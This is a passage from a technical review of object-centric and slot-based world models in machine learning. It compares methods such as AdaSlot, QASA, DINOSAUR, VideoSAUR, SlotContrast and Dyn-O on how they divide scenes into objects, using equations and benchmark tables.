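The body has rank 1 and the wheel has rank 2, which add up to 3, but all four rows together have rank 2 because there are only two variables. The body and wheel therefore share information and count as one object. The wheel can spin while the car stands still, but the wheel's pixels also show where the car is. Every other way of dividing these four pixels also gives ranks that add up to more than 2.

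The answer changes if the scenes include wheels that have come off. The wheel then has its own position $q$, and its pixels no longer depend on $p$. The body still has rank 1 and the wheel rank 2, but all four rows together now have rank 3, so the wheel is a separate object. The result of the test therefore depends on what can vary in the data as well as on what a car is.

For the car with fixed wheels, the theorem guarantees one slot that contains both $p$ and $\theta$, possibly mixed, but it doesn't guarantee a slot for the wheel. The gripper is similar, since its pixels depend on the arm's joints as well as its own opening. Blocks in a stack are separate objects if the data also include them in every other arrangement.

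### Poking the scene

An agent might care most about what it can move without moving anything else. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, built a test close to this idea. Their network, SpelkeNet, learned from video to predict motion in a still image. They give it a virtual poke, which is a small movement at one point, tell it that the camera is still, and let it predict how everything else moves. For each pixel $u$, they average over $R$ pokes in different directions:

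$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} f^{(r)} \cdot d^{(r)}(u).$$

Here $f^{(r)}$ is the poke and $d^{(r)}(u)$ is the predicted movement of the pixel. If a poke moves a car door by 1 unit and the bonnet by 0.9 in the same direction, it adds 0.9 to the bonnet's sum and nothing to the road's, because the road doesn't move. Pixels that score above a threshold form the object. Venkatesh and colleagues also sample several possible futures, because pulling someone's hand may move only the hand or the whole person.

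*Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports that poking the bottom of a stack produced an object that included everything resting on it. Lifting the top block moves only that block, so the extent of the "object" depends on where the poke lands. No single division into slots can represent this, but directed links can. In the paper, the link from object $i$ to object $j$ has a weight equal to the probability that $j$ moves if someone pokes $i$. In a stack, the weight should be high from the bottom block to the top one and low in the other direction.

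The 2026 model, PSI, can also find moving parts, such as the lid of a laptop. On DragAMove, a benchmark for such parts, its masks had a mean overlap of 0.410 with the labelled ones, compared with 0.287 for the better of two earlier methods. These results are only indirect evidence about control, because a poke is an imagined movement, not a command a particular robot could carry out.

*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) suggests treating "moves together" as a matter of degree, measured by how often two parts of a scene would move together across many situations. A car's body and wheels would score higher than two blocks that are sometimes stacked.

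A task can override all of these criteria. A driver deciding whether to brake can treat a car as one object, but a mechanic changing a tyre has to treat the tyre as a separate object.

| Criterion | Car | Stack of blocks | Arm with gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common motion | One until the wheels turn | One until a block slides | One until the gripper opens |
| Perceptual grouping | Separate tyres if they look different | Separate blocks if they look different | Separate gripper if it looks different |
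| Independent rendering | One, unless wheels come off | One per block, if blocks can be anywhere | One |
| Independent control | Separate wheels if something can turn them alone | Each block together with those above it | Separate gripper, but moving the arm moves both |
| Task | One for braking, several for changing a tyre | One for pushing, several for unstacking | One for avoiding obstacles, two for grasping |

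### Too few slots and too many

Most slot encoders have no explicit criterion for what counts as an object, and their fixed number of slots, $K$, strongly affects how finely they divide a scene. If $K$ is too small, some slots have to hold several objects. If it is too large, the model may split one object into fragments, spread the background over duplicate slots, or leave some slots without any pixels. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) attributes fragmentation to making all the slots available from the start of training, when the reconstruction loss lets several of them share an object.

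Both faults make a world model harder to read. If two blocks share a slot, a graph of links between slots can't show them colliding. If one block occupies two slots, the graph may show a strong link between its halves, which someone could mistake for an interaction between two objects.

In *Adaptive Slot Attention*, Fan, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how the slot count $K$ affects DINOSAUR, a slot model that reconstructs pretrained image features instead of pixels. They tested it on MOVi-E, a synthetic dataset with an average of 12 objects per scene and at most 23, and COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. In the table, precision is the share of pixel pairs in the same slot that belong to the same object, so merging objects lowers it. Recall is the share of pixel pairs from the same object that are in the same slot, so splitting an object lowers it.

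| Data and number of slots | Precision | Recall | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-E, 3 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| MOVi-E, 9 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| MOVi-E, 13 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| MOVi-E, 24 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| COCO, 6 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| COCO, 33 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

On MOVi-E, FG-ARI is highest with 9 slots, fewer than the average number of objects, while mBO is highest with 24. One likely reason is that FG-ARI counts pairs of pixels, and an object with ten times as many pixels has about a hundred times as many pairs. Splitting a large object therefore lowers FG-ARI much more than merging two small ones. mBO gives every object equal weight, so the score used to choose $K$ also affects which mistakes are tolerated.

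The type of decoder, as well as the number of slots, affects what a model groups into one slot. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), which introduced DINOSAUR, reports that the model sometimes puts related objects in one slot and that the decoder influences this. Fan and colleagues chose a decoder that draws each slot separately because it is better at telling apart objects of the same kind.

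### Choosing the number for each scene

Fan and colleagues' own method, AdaSlot, starts with as many slots as any scene should need. A small network computes the probability $\pi_i$ of keeping slot $i$, and a random draw then keeps or drops it. The decoder sets the masks of dropped slots to zero and rescales the others. The loss adds a price $\lambda$ for every slot the model expects to keep:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \pi_i.$$

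Roughly, a slot is worth keeping if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than $\lambda$. Suppose a separate slot for the wheels lowers the error by 0.3. The wheels keep their slot at $\lambda = 0.1$ but lose it at $\lambda = 0.5$, the values Fan and colleagues used for MOVi-E and COCO. AdaSlot adapts the number of slots to each scene, but a person still sets the level of detail by choosing $\lambda$.

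AdaSlot's FG-ARI was 0.77 on MOVi-E, slightly above that of the best model with a fixed number of slots. On COCO it was 0.39, far above the 0.21 of a model with 33 fixed slots but below the 0.42 of a model with six. But someone had to score several models against labels to find that six was best.

*QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that AdaSlot's two goals conflict, since reconstruction favours more slots and the penalty favours fewer. It selects slots by quality instead. A slot wins an image patch if it has the largest share of attention there, and its quality is the fraction of its total attention that falls on patches it wins. For example, a slot with shares of 0.9 and 0.8 on two patches it wins and 0.3 on one it loses has a quality of $1.7/2.0 = 0.85$. During training, the method adds slots in order of quality until they cover 80% of the patches, skipping any that mostly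 repeat what is already covered. Only the selected slots contribute fully to the reconstruction.

QASA reached an mBO of 0.367 on COCO, compared with 0.350 for SPOT, a strong model with a fixed number of slots. On MOVi-E, SPOT scored slightly higher (0.401 against 0.391), and AdaSlot scored 0.298. The number of slots QASA starts with has little effect on its mBO, which on MOVi-E was 0.391 with 30 slots and 0.387 with 64. After training, QASA does not select among its slots. All of them compete for patches, and the number of objects is the number of slots that win at least one. A world model built on QASA would still need a rule for handling the slots that win none.

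Other methods correct how a scene is divided into slots as the model trains. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* starts with a few slots and adds more where the reconstruction is poor, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) merges slots whose attention maps overlap.

### Keeping parts and wholes

A model could avoid the choice by representing the car and its wheels at different levels. Stacked Capsule Autoencoders learned such part-whole structure without labels, and PSGNet built a hierarchical graph of a scene. In *Object-centric Learning with Cyclic Walks between Parts and Whole* (2023), the "parts" are image features and the "wholes" are slots, so despite the title, the method doesn't produce one slot for a car and others for its wheels.

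In *HSA*, Madan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three sets of slots on the same image features. On COCO, the set of two slots divides an image into foreground and background, the set of six divides it into categories such as cars and people, and the set of eleven divides it into individual objects. An extra loss encourages each finer slot to resemble a coarser one. Madan and colleagues used labelled masks for 10% of the training images because, they argue, categories are human constructs that a model can't discover from appearance alone.

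| Adjusted Rand index on COCO | Foreground | Categories | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSA | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.471 |
| Best single-level model, same share of labels | 0.522 | 0.431 | 0.371 |
| Best single-level model, no labels | 0.299 | 0.406 | 0.367 |

Labels account for much of the improvement at the foreground level but little of it at the other two. HSA's finest level is the whole car, so its hierarchy groups cars together and doesn't divide them into parts.

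### The annotator's choice

Segmentation scores can't settle which division is right, because they compare a model's masks with outlines that somebody drew at a chosen level of detail. Suppose a car covers 100 pixels, 10 of them on its wheels. The mBO depends on whether the annotator outlined the car as a whole or its body and wheels separately:

| Model | Label: whole car | Labels: body and wheels |
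|---|---|---|
| One slot for the car | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One slot for the body, one for the wheels | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The model with one slot scores higher than the other model under one set of labels and much lower under the other set, although neither model has changed. *Toward Open-World Video Segmentation over Long Horizons* (2026) found a similar effect on ten indoor scans, where changing the level of detail in the reference labels changed every method's results.

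Annotators also disagree with each other. For *PartNet* (2018), a dataset of 3D shapes with labelled parts, some annotators divided the same part more finely than others despite detailed instructions. The researchers merged parts that annotators often confused and removed some that were hard to distinguish, which raised average consistency by 13.5%, to 83.3%.

A physical definition of an object still requires judgement. To build SpelkeBench, a test set of 500 images, Venkatesh and colleagues took existing outlines and removed the sky and the ground, then inspected the rest by hand and removed things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. *UnSAMv2* (2025) makes the choice explicit by letting the user set the level of detail with a continuous control.

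When scoring slots, *Unsupervised Open-Vocabulary Object Localization in Videos* (2023) classifies each slot that overlaps a labelled object as holding a single object, part of one, or a group. This shows whether a low score comes from merging objects or splitting them, although what counts as a "part" still depends on the labels.

### Does the ambiguity matter?

One reply is that slots only have to be useful. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* calls it overly restrictive to judge models mainly by whether each slot isolates one object, and urges researchers to test them on practical tasks as well. A robot that only pushes a stack as a whole loses nothing if one slot represents the whole stack. C-SWM predicted Pong about equally well with one slot and with three.

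This is a good defence of slots as a tool for prediction, but it requires giving up the claim that they reveal the true objects in a scene. The defence is also weaker for a world model that people want to reuse, because a robot that later has to unstack the blocks needs a different division. A person reading the model also needs to know the level of detail to tell whether a missing link means that two blocks don't interact or that both are in the same slot.

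Even if the objection is right, the theorems still support a weaker claim, that slots match the units the rank test defines if the theorems' assumptions hold. To learn whether a wheel is spinning, someone would then have to find its angle inside the car's slot, perhaps with a probe. Finer slots would make this easier if they followed real parts, since a person can regroup a body and four wheels into a car. Arbitrary fragments are much less useful, because the model may split the same car differently in the next scene.

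## Does the division into objects hold in visually complex scenes?

Slot Attention separates plain coloured solids almost perfectly, but it fails on textured objects and photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* tested it on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two synthetic datasets that put scanned household objects in front of photographic backgrounds. Even with a stronger image encoder than the original, Slot Attention produced masks that scored about the same as masks made by dividing every image into identical regular blocks.

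### Why texture defeats pixel reconstruction

Suppose a block with black and white stripes lies on a white table, and a model has two slots that each store a single brightness. The image has four patches: a black stripe with brightness 0, and a white stripe and two pieces of table, all with brightness 1. If one slot represents the block and the other represents the table, the best value for the block is 0.5, and the total squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. If one slot represents the black stripe and the other represents the three white patches, the error is zero.

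Real slots store more than one number, so they could in principle describe the stripes. But matching colours reduces the error quickly, and the model may never learn to do more than that. On simple datasets this does little harm, because most objects have a single colour.

DINOSAUR, the model that *Bridging the Gap* introduced, changes what the slots have to reconstruct. It uses DINO, a vision network that learned without labels to give similar descriptions to altered versions of the same image. DINO outputs a feature vector for each patch, and patches on the same object tend to have similar vectors. DINOSAUR groups these vectors with Slot Attention and trains its decoder's output $y$ to match the features $h$:

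$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - h \rVert^2.$$

In the example, a feature might be 0.9 on one stripe, 0.8 on the other, and 0.1 on both pieces of table. Grouping by object now gives an error of 0.005, and grouping by colour gives about 0.33.

Using DINO features as the reconstruction target mattered more than using them as input. When the slots received DINO features but had to reconstruct pixels, the masks came out as stripes. When the input came from an ordinary network trained from scratch but the target was DINO features, the model found objects about as well as the full version. Features from four pretraining methods all worked as targets on COCO photographs, with FG-ARI between 0.377 and 0.409.

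Much of the division is already present in the DINO features. Clustering them with k-means, without slots, beat both Slot Attention and SLATE. The patches also limit the resolution of DINOSAUR's masks. For photographs, the masks have only 14 by 14 cells, so an object much smaller than a cell is unlikely to get its own slot.

### Learning from how patches move

Reconstructing each video frame separately ignores motion, which is one of the best clues to which parts of a scene belong to the same object. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2023) introduced VideoSAUR, a model that uses this clue. For every patch in the current frame, its slots must predict where similar patches will be in a later frame.

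The target comes from the pretrained features. Let $A_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between patch $i$ now and patch $j$ later. VideoSAUR ignores negative similarities and turns the rest into probabilities:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{A_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{n:\, A_{in} \geq 0} e^{A_{in}/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a patch on the red block has similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to three later patches. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.075, which worked best, the probabilities are 98%, 2% and almost 0%, so the task is mostly to predict where the patch went. At 0.3 they are 70%, 26% and 5%, and the task is closer to predicting which patches look alike. Patches on the same block have similar targets because they look alike and move together, so one slot can easily predict all of them.

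On MOVi-C, the similarity loss alone gave an FG-ARI of 0.608, compared with 0.402 for feature reconstruction. On real YouTube videos it scored lower than reconstruction (0.262 against 0.354), and the two losses together scored highest (0.395). The similarity loss also worked with a moving camera. When Zadaianchuk and colleagues switched from a dataset with a fixed camera to a similar one with a moving camera, VideoSAUR's score rose from 0.557 to 0.625. The score of SAVi trained on optical flow fell from 0.194 to 0.027, because a moving camera makes everything in the picture move.

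VideoSAUR could still reassign a slot to another object in long videos. SlotContrast, the model from *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, addresses this with a loss that compares each slot $s_{t-1}^i$ with the slots in the next frame:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(s_{t-1}^i,\, s_t^i)/\tau}}{\sum_{s' \neq s_t^i} e^{\text{sim}(s_{t-1}^i,\, s')/\tau}}.$$

The loss is low if slot $i$ resembles itself one frame later and differs from the other slots $s'$, which come from every video in the training batch. SlotContrast starts every video from the same learned set of slot vectors. If the loss compared slots only within one video, the slots could stay stable and distinct by keeping their starting values, whatever the video showed. The batch-wide loss penalises this because slot 3, for example, would then be the same in every video. On MOVi-C, the batch-wide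 comparison raised FG-ARI by 19.6 points over feature reconstruction, about four times the gain from comparing within a video.

The table gives FG-ARI over whole clips.

| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube, 6 frames | YouTube, up to 76 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed regular blocks | 0.242 | 0.360 | 0.24 | not tested |
| SAVi | 0.222 | 0.428 | 0.111 | not tested |
| STEVE | 0.361 | 0.506 | 0.200 | 0.15 |
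| VideoSAUR | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.395 | 0.289 |
| SlotContrast | 0.693 | 0.829 | not tested | 0.380 |

Part of SlotContrast's lead on YouTube comes from newer pretrained features. With the same features, VideoSAUR scored 0.312. VideoSAUR's masks fitted the objects better than SlotContrast's on both synthetic datasets, with an mBO of 0.389 against 0.327 on MOVi-C.

These scores are much better than those of the earlier models, but someone reading the slots would still find many errors in real footage. Occlusion is a particular weakness. On MOVi-C clips where one object disappears completely behind another, SlotContrast's mBO for the hidden objects was only 0.21, compared with 0.16 for feature reconstruction alone.

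More consistent slots don't always make prediction easier. When SlotFormer learned to predict ten frames ahead from SlotContrast's slots, the FG-ARI of the predicted masks rose from 0.507 to 0.638 on MOVi-C, but it stayed at about 0.705 on MOVi-E, where the camera moves, and rose only from 0.274 to 0.292 on YouTube.

### Unfamiliar objects

A scene may also contain objects unlike any in the model's training data. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled study of this in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, before pretrained features became common. They trained 250 models on five synthetic datasets, using four object-centric designs and two kinds of unstructured autoencoder. At test time, they gave one object a new colour, a new shape, or a texture copied from Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. They checked the masks and trained small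 networks to predict each object's properties from its slot.

New colours and shapes rarely affected the masks, but the new texture sometimes made them moderately worse. The properties of the unchanged objects remained about as easy to predict. Predictions for the altered object often got much worse, and retraining the small networks on altered scenes hardly helped, so the slot itself had lost information. This is a fairly good result for interpretability, because an unfamiliar object makes only its own slot unreliable. C-SWM did worse in a similar test, where unfamiliar objects caused its feature maps to mix several objects.

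Changes to the whole scene had less predictable effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square did little harm to the masks, but cropping and enlarging the image often made them much worse. Dittadi and colleagues found that performance dropped little when scenes contained more objects than those in training. However, their datasets were all synthetic, and each object's properties were independent of the others', which is seldom true in real scenes such as kitchens or streets.

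### Dyn-O and the Procgen games

Slots that produce good masks on videos may not help a world model predict. In *Dyn-O*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether slots help prediction on Procgen, a collection of two-dimensional video games whose levels vary in layout and appearance. Their model, also called Dyn-O, learns slots first and then dynamics.

A frozen pretrained network called Cosmos turns each frame into 196 patch features. Slot Attention groups these into 31 to 63 slots, depending on the game, and a decoder reconstructs both the features and the frame. On its own, this method often split one fish across several slots. Wang and colleagues therefore used SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model, to mark the objects during training, so that each slot could take features only from its own marked object.

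Running SAM2 at every step of a game would be slow, so Dyn-O learns to work without it. After $n$ of $N$ training updates, the probability of leaving out the masks is

$$p = \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+N)}.$$

Dyn-O phases out the masks early in training. Training on a million frames for 15 passes, in batches of 64, takes about 234,000 updates. After 1% of these updates, Dyn-O leaves out the masks 63% of the time, and by the halfway point it leaves them out 94% of the time.

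This brief guidance raised FG-ARI from 0.33 to 0.51 on average over four games. Using the masks permanently gave 0.74. The results varied a lot by game. In Bigfish, Dyn-O scored 0.80, compared with 0.54 without any masks, but in Starpilot it scored 0.47, compared with 0.49 without them. In Coinrun, even permanent masks gave only 0.33.

For the dynamics, each slot first gathers information from all the slots and the action $a_t$ through attention:

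$$u_t^k = \text{Attention}\big(\text{query} = z_t^k;\ \text{keys and values} = [z_t^1, \dots, z_t^K, a_t]\big).$$

A state-space model, a kind of recurrent network suited to long sequences, then updates a separate memory for each slot, using the same weights for every slot. Small networks use these memories to predict the next slots, the reward and whether the game has ended. As in SlotFormer, the order of the slots has no meaning.

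Dyn-O also splits each slot into static features, such as colour, and dynamic features, such as position. FIOC-WM makes a similar split, but Dyn-O has explicit training terms to enforce it. The static features of a slot must stay the same over time and differ from those of other slots, while the dynamic features must supply whatever else is needed to rebuild the slot. Another network is trained to detect whether a static part and a dynamic part come from the same slot. The dynamic features are trained to make this difficult, which makes them less likely to duplicate the colour.

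Wang and colleagues tested the split in Coinrun by training linear classifiers to place each property in one of ten ranges:

| Accuracy in Coinrun (%) | Red value | Horizontal position | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slot | 83.5 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| Static features | 67.3 | 34.9 | 75.3 |
| Dynamic features | 47.7 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Random features | 25.8 | 29.3 | 73.3 |

The static features contain little information about position, but the dynamic features still contain a fair amount about colour. The two were still separate enough that when Wang and colleagues swapped the static features of the player's character between two scenes, the character changed colour but moved as before in a 30-step rollout.

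The main experiment compared Dyn-O's rollouts with those of DreamerV3, which received the same frozen Cosmos features. Both models learned from the first 200 levels of each game and predicted 20 steps ahead in 500 unseen levels. A third model kept Dyn-O's dynamics but treated each of the 196 patches as a slot. The table gives averages over the six games with reported scores. FVD measures how far the predicted videos are from real ones, SSIM compares local structure, and PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel accuracy.

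| Prediction at step 20 | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.42 | 692.5 | 0.56 | 15.70 |
| Dyn-O with patches | 0.41 | 538.4 | 0.53 | 16.10 |
| Dyn-O with slots | 0.33 | 361.3 | 0.62 | 16.34 |

Comparison with the patch version separates the effect of slots from that of the other design choices. The patch version achieves nearly half of the improvement in FVD but almost none of the improvement in LPIPS, so the LPIPS improvement seems to depend on the slots.

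Dyn-O had better FVD than DreamerV3 in all six games, but each model had the better PSNR in three. Dyn-O's average PSNR was higher, but without Dodgeball, DreamerV3's would be slightly higher. In Caveflyer, the game for which Dyn-O used the most slots, DreamerV3 did better on every measure except FVD. Wang and colleagues excluded maze games and one game in which colour matters, so the selection somewhat favoured objects that move independently.

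This comparison measured prediction, not the scores of agents that use the models. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained policies on the frozen slots alone, without planning or practising inside the world model. In Bigfish, these policies earned an average reward of 7.67, against 0.90 for policies that used raw Cosmos features. The test did not include DreamerV3.

### The cost of more objects

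The number of attention scores in Dyn-O, like the number of messages in C-SWM, grows with the square of the number of slots. There are $31^2 = 961$ scores with 31 slots, 3,969 with 63 slots, and 38,416 with 196 patches. Using slots takes much less computation than using patches, but a model with a single state vector avoids this computation altogether. Zidan and colleagues list this quadratic growth among the main weaknesses of object-centric world models.

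Decoding can also require a lot of memory, because the usual decoder draws the whole image once per slot. VideoSAUR instead combines the slots first and decodes each patch once, which cut memory use from 70 to 24 gigabytes with 24 slots. However, this decoder does less to make the slots hold separate objects. Some training runs with ordinary reconstruction found no objects, but this did not happen with the similarity loss.

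Slot world models used for control still tend to involve few objects. Nazirjonov and colleagues (2026) used four slots for the block-pushing task and three for the scene with a cube. Success in such small scenes is weak evidence that these models would work in a room with fifty objects, where binding and pairwise computation are both harder.

### Do segmentation models make slots unnecessary?

If Dyn-O needs a segmentation model to find the fish, it may not need a slot encoder. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* argues that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. It compares slot models with two segmentation models, SAM, which was trained on 11 million images, and HQES, which was trained on 151,000. Neither segmentation model was trained on the MOVi datasets.

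| Model | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | MOVi-C: mBO | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | MOVi-E: mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 0.670 | 0.345 | 0.711 | 0.242 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 0.733 | 0.442 | 0.711 | 0.299 |
| HQES | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.872 | 0.638 |
| SAM | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.697 |

The difference in mBO is very large, while the difference in FG-ARI depends on the slot model. SlotContrast, which is not in this comparison, reached an FG-ARI of 0.848 on individual MOVi-E frames, level with SAM, although it had trained on MOVi-E videos. Slots can thus separate objects about as well as SAM in familiar scenes, but their outlines are much looser. SAM and HQES also had the advantage of training on masks, which the slot models lacked, but *Are We Done* argues that there is no good reason to refuse such data when it is available.

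Its second experiment, OCCAM, tests whether separating objects helps with a practical task. Image classifiers often rely on the background, for instance by using water to recognise a waterbird. OCCAM segments the image into masks. For each mask, it replaces everything outside the mask with grey, crops and enlarges what remains, and gives the result to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It then chooses the mask that seems to show the main object and uses CLIP's classification of that object.

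OCCAM can choose a mask in two ways. One picks the mask for which a group of CLIP models is most certain. The other picks the mask that gives the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing that label in advance.

| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on the whole image | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 | 87.2 |
| Slot masks, chosen by certainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 | 95.2 |
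| HQES masks, chosen by certainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 95.2 |
| Slot masks, chosen with the label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| HQES masks, chosen with the label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 | 100.0 |

The Waterbirds and UrbanCars figures are for the group of images on which each method did worst. The near-perfect scores all depend on using the correct label to choose a mask. *Are We Done* presents them as a way to separate the quality of the masks from the difficulty of choosing one. They are useful for that, but no deployed system could achieve them, because it would not have the label. Without the label, masks still greatly improved scores on ImageNet-D but lowered them on ImageNet-9. HQES masks matched or beat slot masks in every column. Since OCCAM passed both kinds of mask to CLIP, the table compares outlines and does not test the contents of the slot vectors.

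### What a mask leaves out

A world model needs more information than object masks provide. According to Kim, object-centric states should preserve which objects exist, how they persist and how they interact. A mask in one frame shows only which objects exist. It doesn't give an object's speed, link it to the same object in the next frame or describe what happens when two objects meet.

OCCAM's crops lose part of each object's state, because enlarging every object to fill the image removes its position and size. The red block would give nearly the same crop at either end of the table, so the crop is good for naming the block but useless for predicting whether it will hit the blue one. Restoring the coordinates would be simple, but someone still has to decide what the state should contain and train a model to supply it. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026)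 accepts that learning to separate objects and to represent them at the same time has failed on natural images. It takes the masks as given, but still has to train a network to describe each object.

The argument about persistence is weaker than the other two, because SAM2 can follow a mask through a video. Such a tracker could replace much of a slot encoder, and Dyn-O already does so in part. The transition model and any links between objects would still have to be learned.

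Segmentation models also divide a scene the way their training masks did, which may not suit an agent. When editing images by moving an object, Venkatesh and colleagues got better results with segments that group what moves together than with SAM's segments. So *Are We Done* is a strong argument against judging slot models by their masks, but a much weaker one against dividing a world model's state into objects.

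### Objects in models without slots

A more fundamental challenge is that large unstructured networks may learn about objects anyway. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to tell from two patch vectors, $x$ and $y$, whether the patches belong to the same object:

$$\text{same}(x, y) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big).$$

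A probe trained to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object was right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2, 84.2% on a network trained to classify images and 82.9% on CLIP. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe also beat one that could use only each patch's object class, so the networks represent more than the class of object each patch shows. When Li and colleagues removed this information from the network's activations, its performance on other tasks fell, so the network uses it.

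The probe reached only 76.3% on MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of an image. Yet DINOSAUR found objects almost as well when trained to reconstruct MAE features as when trained to reconstruct DINO features. Slots can apparently form even when the signal the probe measures is weak.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the high average accuracy hides a limit. Two patches of the same object tend to be close together, and the signal fades with the distance $d$ between them:

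$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\, e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

On COCO, the average probability for patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on the smallest objects and 61.6% on the largest. It was also 12 to 13 points less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even after Singal controlled for distance. Two chairs side by side are therefore harder to tell apart than a chair and a dog, which makes it difficult to follow one particular chair.

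These networks encode single images and don't predict what will happen. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed two unstructured world models of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. In IRIS, a linear probe explained 83% of the variation in the ball's position before the transition model and 85% after it, so the position was mostly available from the image encoder already. But Maes and colleagues report that probes recovered a cube's orientation poorly from LeWorldModel and two other unstructured models.

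A model's predictions can also show what it has learned about objects. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* found objects with virtual pokes, as SpelkeNet later did. If two objects might move together, one can poke the first while holding a patch on the second still, and see whether the model predicts that the first will move alone. This method can find objects in a network without object slots, but someone must first choose where to poke and what to hold still.

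Much current large-scale work uses unstructured models, including V-JEPA 2.1, which *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* places in the same line of work as LeWorldModel. If such models contain usable object information, slots are no longer the only way to get it. Slots would still have the advantage of putting one object's information in a known place, whereas in the networks that Li and colleagues and Singal studied, information about a large object is spread over many patches that the network links only weakly.

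## Does changing one slot change one object?

Changing the red block's slot should change only the red block, unless the same change to a real red block would also affect the blue block. Papers on world models use "intervention" for three operations that test different parts of this claim.

| Operation | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or swap a slot and decode the result | Which part of the picture the slot controls | Whether the transition model uses the slot in the same way |
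| Hide a slot from the transition model | Whether the other slots help to predict the hidden object | Whether those objects affect it |
| Change the world and compare the outcomes | What the change really caused | Whether a model would predict it |

### What a full test would involve

A full test combines an edit to the slot with the same change to the world. Suppose the red block is sliding towards the blue one. A researcher saves the simulator's state and, in a copy, moves the red block 3 cm sideways so that it will miss. Running the simulator from both states gives two true futures. The researcher then makes the same change to the red slot and rolls out the model twice, with and without the edit. For slot $j$ after $\ell$ steps, the predicted and true effects are

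$$\hat\Delta_\ell^j = \hat z_\ell^j(\text{edited}) - \hat z_\ell^j(\text{original}), \qquad \Delta_\ell^j = z_\ell^j(\text{moved}) - z_\ell^j(\text{original}),$$

where $z$ without a hat is the encoding of a simulator frame. The effects should match for every slot at every step.

Suppose that without the edit, the blocks would have met at step 4 and the blue block would have slid 5 cm by step 8. The edit's true effect on the blue block is then zero up to step 4 and −5 cm at step 8. If the model's blue block moves right after the edit, either the red slot also describes the blue block or the transition model links the two blocks when it shouldn't. If the blue block still slides 5 cm, the transition model may have taken the red block's position from another slot.

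The test also needs controls, because an edit can disturb the whole rollout by producing a state unlike anything in training. The researcher should compare the edit with a random edit of the same size and with an edit meant for the other block.

### Editing and swapping slots

Most editing experiments are judged only by looking at the edited images. In *Object-Centric Slot Diffusion* (2023), example images of textured solids show that discarding a slot removed its object, provided that the slots had separated the objects almost perfectly. In *LinSlot*, swaps of single attributes between two objects in one image are also judged by eye. Every method in the comparison made the swaps faithfully on both a plain and a textured dataset, so the images didn't distinguish methods whose numerical scores differed.

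Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCo-SAVi*, measured what edits do. They started from Invariant Slot Attention (ISA), in which each slot has an appearance vector, a position and a single number for scale. They changed one of these, decoded the slot, and compared its new mask $M_e$ with a target $M_t$, the old mask after the requested move or resizing:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|M_e \cap M_t|}{|M_e| + |M_t|}.$$

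They also measured how strongly an object's decoded size responds to its scale number. A response of 1 means that asking for an object to be 50% larger makes it 50% larger. The table gives results for Obj3D, a set of scenes with coloured solids. SlotAug is an earlier method for controlling slots.

| Edit on Obj3D | ISA | SlotAug | GeoCo-SAVi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object ($F_1$, %) | 86.4 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
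| Resize an object ($F_1$, %) | 62.8 | 82.2 | 92.7 |
| Swap appearance ($F_1$, %) | 75.7 | 78.2 | 91.1 |
| Size response (ideal is 1) | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1.03 |

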